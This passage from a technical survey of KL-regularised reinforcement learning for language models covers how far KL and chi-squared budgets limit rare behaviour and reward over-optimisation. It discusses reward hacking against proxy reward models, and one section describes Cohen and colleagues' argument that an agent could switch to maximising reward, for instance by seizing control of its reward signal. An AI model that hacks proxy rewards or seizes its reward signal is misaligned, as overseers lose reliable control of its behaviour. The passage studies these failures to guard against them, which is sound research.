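| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | β = 0 | A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward |
| DeepTool, for reasoning with tools | β = 0 | – |

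The last entry comes from the training settings in *DeepTool* (2026), which keeps the KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. The table covers open models and research recipes, so developers of closed models may do something different. The table includes *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the absence of a penalty is not limited to small experiments.

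Lambert's statement that Kimi models use no reference model seems to conflict with the mirror-descent account of K2, but he probably means that they use no fixed reference. The regression compares the new policy with the one that generated the data, which limits each update but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

The main argument for dropping the penalty is that an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the developer has less need to keep the model close to its starting point. But without the penalty, nothing in the objective protects the starting model's abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Lambert suggests that the training process itself partly protects them, since models that learn from their own responses tend to find solutions relatively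 close to where they started.

Divergence between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained on them has become more pressing. Large training systems often learn from responses that an earlier version of the model wrote, and the generation software can compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. In the TMax experiments, instability was absent when the agent took fewer than five turns and increased beyond ten. Several recent methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies, instead of penalising distance from the starting model.

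An ordinary KL penalty can still help in these conditions. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles using responses from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilised it, whether they used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They cite earlier work to add that regular resets can close the remaining performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

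## What a KL budget does not protect against

A KL budget keeps behaviour that is rare under the reference policy fairly rare. When the reward is only a proxy for the intended one, the budget does not ensure that raising the proxy reward also increases the intended reward.

### Rare events stay uncommon

Suppose the reference policy gives some harmful kind of response with probability p, and a new policy gives it with probability q. Recording only whether a response is harmful discards information, so it cannot increase the KL divergence:

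kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε

The highest possible q is therefore the solution of kl(q‖p) = ε above p. This limit holds for every reward, however wrong.

| Reference probability | Highest probability at 0.01 nats | At 0.1 nats | At 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 3.1% |

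A KL budget of half a nat lets a policy raise the probability of an event from one in a million to one in twenty. Guaranteeing that the probability stays below one in a thousand requires a budget of at most about 0.006 nats. Budgets in language model training are often much larger. Ziegler and colleagues used 8 nats as one of their targets, which would let a policy always give a kind of response that the reference gives once in 2,900 times.

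The earlier range bound, √(ε/2) for rewards between 0 and 1, limits the loss of true reward as well as the gain. A stronger guarantee requires knowing something about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

### Over-optimising a proxy

Suppose the rewards in the four-arm example are a proxy that is correct for arms 1 to 3, but the true reward of arm 4 is 0. The reference policy rarely takes arm 4, so the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference is 0.78. The table shows the results of tilting the reference by the proxy.

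| η | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.444 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.565 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.666 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 1.013 | 0.799 | 0.424 |
| 10 | 1.922 | 0.930 | 0.238 |
| ∞ | 2.996 | 1.000 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.63 nats and then falls, although the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Writing r* for the true reward, the same differentiation that gave the variance formula gives

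d E_{π_η}[r*] / dη = Cov_{π_η}(r*, r)

The true reward rises as long as it is positively correlated with the reward being maximised under the current policy. Even a strong positive correlation under the reference policy therefore guarantees only that the first small step away from that policy raises the true reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect on GPT-3 series models. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

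With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are different for each method and proxy. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The best-of-n gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning gain at e² ≈ 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

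Bigger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. It also found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty had an effect like stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

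Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the error were independent normal noise, a fixed fraction of every proxy gain would be a gain in true reward, namely Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(error)). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their design also excludes any gap between the labels and what people want.

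Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rates still declined at high KL divergence.

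### What carries over to the true reward

Mroueh gives an upper bound on the true reward of a policy π_η that tilts by the proxy:

E_{π_η}[r*] ≤ E_{π_η}[r] − β ln E_{π*_η}[exp(η(r − r*))]

Here π*_η is the policy that tilts by the true reward at the same temperature. The bound holds because π_η cannot score higher than π*_η on the regularised true objective. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian and the last term, with both rewards centred on their reference averages, is at least δ KL(π*_η‖π_ref), then the true gain is at most

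σ√(2 KL(π_η‖π_ref)) − δ KL(π*_η‖π_ref)

This resembles the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with a square-root gain and a linear loss, but the decline here comes from the assumption about δ. In the four-arm example at η = 10, the true reward is 0.24, while the general bound allows 0.81.

A developer needs a lower bound on the true gain more than an upper one. The true gain equals the proxy gain minus the increase in the average of the error r − r*. The error is a function of the action, as a reward is, so the earlier bounds on gains apply to it. If the error is always between −ξ and ξ, its average can rise by at most ξ√(2ε). If it is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_e² under the reference, its average can rise by at most σ_e√(2ε). In the four-arm example, with a budget of half a nat and errors of at most 0.1 in absolute value, the best policy gains 0.348 in proxy reward and therefore at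 least 0.248 in true reward.

These guarantees depend on errors in responses that the reference almost never gives. A developer rarely has data on them.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If large errors are common enough, no lower bound of this kind exists. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. When the reward is heavy-tailed, even a tiny KL budget allows an unlimited expected reward, as noted earlier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out the consequences when the reward is a proxy.

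They construct a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) ln( (c/t)/P(reward > t) )

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, −ln P(proxy reward > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. A policy can then raise the mean proxy reward by a fixed amount by moving a little probability to outcomes with proxy reward above t, and the KL divergence this requires tends to zero as t rises. If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in it also tends to zero as the divergence does, so in the limit the whole gain in the proxy is error.

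Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. A policy raises the probability of an error above t to 1/√t and changes nothing else.

| Threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 | 0 |
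| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0 |

If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a budget of 0.0045 nats would let the average error rise by only 0.095. The limit on rare events still holds here, because the last policy exploits the error only once in 10,000 responses. By "catastrophic" failure, Kwa and colleagues mean that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes frequent harm.

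Errors that are independent of the true reward and have light enough tails do much less damage. Tilting by the sum of two independent quantities tilts each of them separately, so the true reward rises with η exactly as it would without the error. The only harm is that tilting the error uses up part of the KL budget. If the true reward and the error are both normal, each uses a share of the budget proportional to its variance.

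Independence is essential to this result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal, and the proxy adds normal noise of variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and no noise otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every V. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy region, so selecting for them can never raise the average V above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours values near 1.)

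"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed rewards. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

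These tests suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models, although no search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests measured the reward and not its error, but if the reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, because two heavy-tailed parts rarely have a light-tailed sum. If the tails are light, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from dependence between error and quality, as with arm 4.

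A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. This is harmless if extreme scores are mistakes, but a trading system rewarded on clipped profits would be penalised no more for an enormous loss than for a loss at the clipping limit.

### The chi-squared remedy

Limiting the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference, can control errors that a KL budget cannot. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if a quantity has standard deviation s under the reference, its average under π differs from its average under the reference by at most s√χ². This requires finite variance but no other condition on the tails. In the heavy-tailed example, s is 0.87, so a χ² budget of 1 would limit the rise in the average error to 0.87. The χ² divergences of the policies in the table rise from about 10⁴ in the first row to 10¹⁶ in the last, while their KL divergences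 fall.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee for a proxy whose correlation with the true reward under the reference is ρ > 0. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their reference means. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder Z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Under the new policy, Z averages at most √χ², and rearranging gives

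(E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*])/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) ( (E_π[r] − E_ref[r])/σ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(π‖π_ref)) )

where σ and σ* are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the reference. In the four-arm example, this guarantees that the tilted policy at η = 3 gains at least 0.128 in true reward, and it actually gains 0.173. At η = 10 the bound allows a loss of up to 0.040, and the actual loss is 0.032.

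Penalising half the χ² divergence reweights the reference linearly, as in the earlier section on other divergences. As long as no probability reaches zero, the true gain is then exactly

Cov_ref(r*, r)/β

With a KL penalty, the relevant covariance is taken under the tilted policy, so it can turn negative as the policy moves. It is always taken under the reference policy, where the developer has data, if the penalty is χ² instead.

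The next table compares three policies in the four-arm example, all at about 0.73 nats and all chosen using the flawed proxy.

| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | (0.060, 0.250, 0.400, 0.290) | 0.735 | 0.445 |
| Best-of-5 | (0.031, 0.296, 0.446, 0.226) | 0.731 | 0.505 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.32 | (0, 0.469, 0.375, 0.156) | 0.691 | 0.534 |

The χ² penalty is the most cautious about arm 4, which the reference rarely takes. If the proxy had been right about that arm, the order would be reversed. At low enough β, the χ² policy would also always take arm 4.

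Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in five settings. For language models, a larger reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy. The original model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27, so the experiment is strong evidence for using a penalty but only weak evidence for choosing χ² over KL.

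In the other four settings, actions affect later states, and small changes in action probabilities can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, policies with similar insulin doses led to very different glucose levels. There, limiting divergence between distributions of visited states and actions worked better than limiting divergence between action probabilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

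**Training on preferences.** Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), which corresponds to a KL penalty plus half the χ² divergence. The best policy uses the Lambert W function:

π(a) = π_ref(a) W( exp((r(a) − Z)/β) )

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ratio π/π_ref is at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under a KL penalty. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million. The data then need to cover only the policy with which the learner hopes to compete, whereas DPO may need data that cover every policy it could learn.

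They illustrate the difference with an example that has four actions, shown here for 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless action nearly all the rest of the time. It takes each of the other two actions with probability 1 in 2,000. The learner knows that one of these two is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. About 14% of datasets contain neither of them, and in those cases the learner has to guess.

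| Penalty at β = 0.05 | True reward after a wrong guess | After a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| KL and χ² | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the guess is wrong, even the best KL temperature, about 0.145, gives a reward of only 0.47. But if both guesses are equally likely, the two penalties give the same average reward at β = 0.05. Using the χ² term means giving up the possible improvement for protection against the bad case.

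A χ² budget limits how much a policy can favour any rare action, including an excellent one. A χ² budget of 1 can raise a success rate of one in a million to only about 0.1%, while a KL budget of 1 nat can raise it to 9.5%. A χ² penalty relative to a fixed reference therefore suits models that already give good answers fairly often. The mean-reward version of mirror descent also contains a χ² term, but it is measured relative to the latest policy, so it does not limit the total change.

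### Hedging when selecting responses

Best-of-n has the same weakness as training, because each extra draw is another chance to find a response that the proxy overrates. In the four-arm example with the flawed proxy, the true reward peaks at 0.505 with five draws and drops to 0.155 with 32. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

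HedgeTune is an algorithm for stopping at the peak of the true reward. It uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards to find the best n for best-of-n, η for soft best-of-n or μ for best-of-Poisson. The search is easy if the expected true reward has only one peak as this parameter varies. The paper that proposes HedgeTune states a theorem that, for every bounded true reward, the expected true reward is either monotonic in the parameter or has a single turning point.

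That conclusion is too strong. One counterexample has four actions with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities proportional to 1, 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. As η grows, the true reward of the tilted policy rises to about 0.83, falls to about 0.17 and rises again. The conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rises, which is plausible for many proxies.

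Another way to hedge is to smooth the selection, as soft best-of-n does. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and experiments, that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. Always choosing the top score, as ordinary best-of-n does, is less risky when the proxy is accurate.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the reference, and let C be 1 plus the χ² divergence of a good comparison policy from the reference. For C of at least 16, they prove that every method falls short of some such policy by at least

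√C e / 4

on some problem. With e = 0.1 and C = 25, that is 0.125. Extra computation cannot remove this loss, since it comes from missing information about the true reward.

The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm matches this limit up to constants. It uses rejection sampling to draw from a χ²-regularised policy, so extra draws approximate that policy more closely without making it more extreme. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not decline. The algorithm still needs a suitable regularisation strength.

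### A reference that only imitates a trusted policy

The limit on rare events depends on the probabilities the reference policy actually assigns. For a language model, the reference is usually a network trained to predict what people would write, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and an imitator takes it with probability 1%. The divergence of their policy from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people's policy. With a KL budget of half a nat from the imitator, a policy could take the action 22% of the time.

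The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the people's behaviour and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the model's program in bits. For any event that has not yet happened and any model that fits the past, another model behaves identically until the event and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. Its program is longer by D bits, which describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to be reached. Both models fit the past data equally well, so the imitator gives the switching behaviour a weight of at least about 2^(−D).

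An agent that switches to near-maximal reward after the event therefore has a divergence of at most about D ln 2 nats from the imitator. This bound does not depend on how long the agent runs or how much the imitator has learned. With more data, the simplest unprecedented events happen and are no longer unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If D were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, which a budget of 0.001 nats per token would allow after 693,000 tokens.

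The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal, and that the agent is capable enough to find a policy that achieves it. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but does not show that training would reach it.

A defender of KL budgets can also reply that the theorem's budget covers the agent's whole life as one long episode. If a developer enforces a small budget on each short episode separately, the agent cannot use hundreds of nats on one occasion. Real networks may also rule out strange behaviour more readily than an ideal Bayesian imitator would.

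Cohen and colleagues tested the last point by fine-tuning a language model with Mixtral 8x7B as the reference. They found that Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviours very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

One proposal is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything people might do. A policy that stays close to this imitator would avoid actions that people might not take. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, so nobody has been able to test it.

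### Loss of diversity

Even a correct reward and a well-chosen reference can lead to a narrow range of answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal policy itself often concentrates on one kind of answer. This happens because tilting changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities only through the difference in their rewards.

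If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference. Suppose the reference gives one correct answer with probability 0.09, another with probability 0.01, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first correct answer about 90% of the time and the second about 10%. Lowering β makes wrong answers even rarer but leaves the 9-to-1 ratio between the correct answers unchanged.

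Unequal rewards can have a much larger effect. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes about 10^43 times as likely. When the less likely answer has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at exactly one temperature:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / ln( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) )

In one simulation, this formula predicted a switch from the more familiar answer to the better one at β ≈ 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

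When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy is exactly as varied among them as the reference was, so "collapse" is a strong word for this case. If training makes the policy less varied than that, the cause must be something other than the optimum, such as imperfect optimisation.

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the imbalance by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks an anchor z, the most likely answer under the reference among those with a reward of at least some threshold. Every answer y at or above the threshold then receives the reward

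r(z) + β ln( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

Tilting by this reward cancels the reference probability of y, so all the good answers become equally likely. In the example, the second answer's reward rises by 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22, and the policy gives each correct answer half the time. The method reportedly improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

The corrected policy's extra diversity uses more of a KL budget. In the example, its divergence is 2.81 nats, compared with 2.30 for the original optimum. The corrected policy also depends more on the reward being right. An ordinary KL penalty holds down the probability of responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The correction removes that restraint for every response above the threshold, including unlikely ones whose proxy reward is too high.
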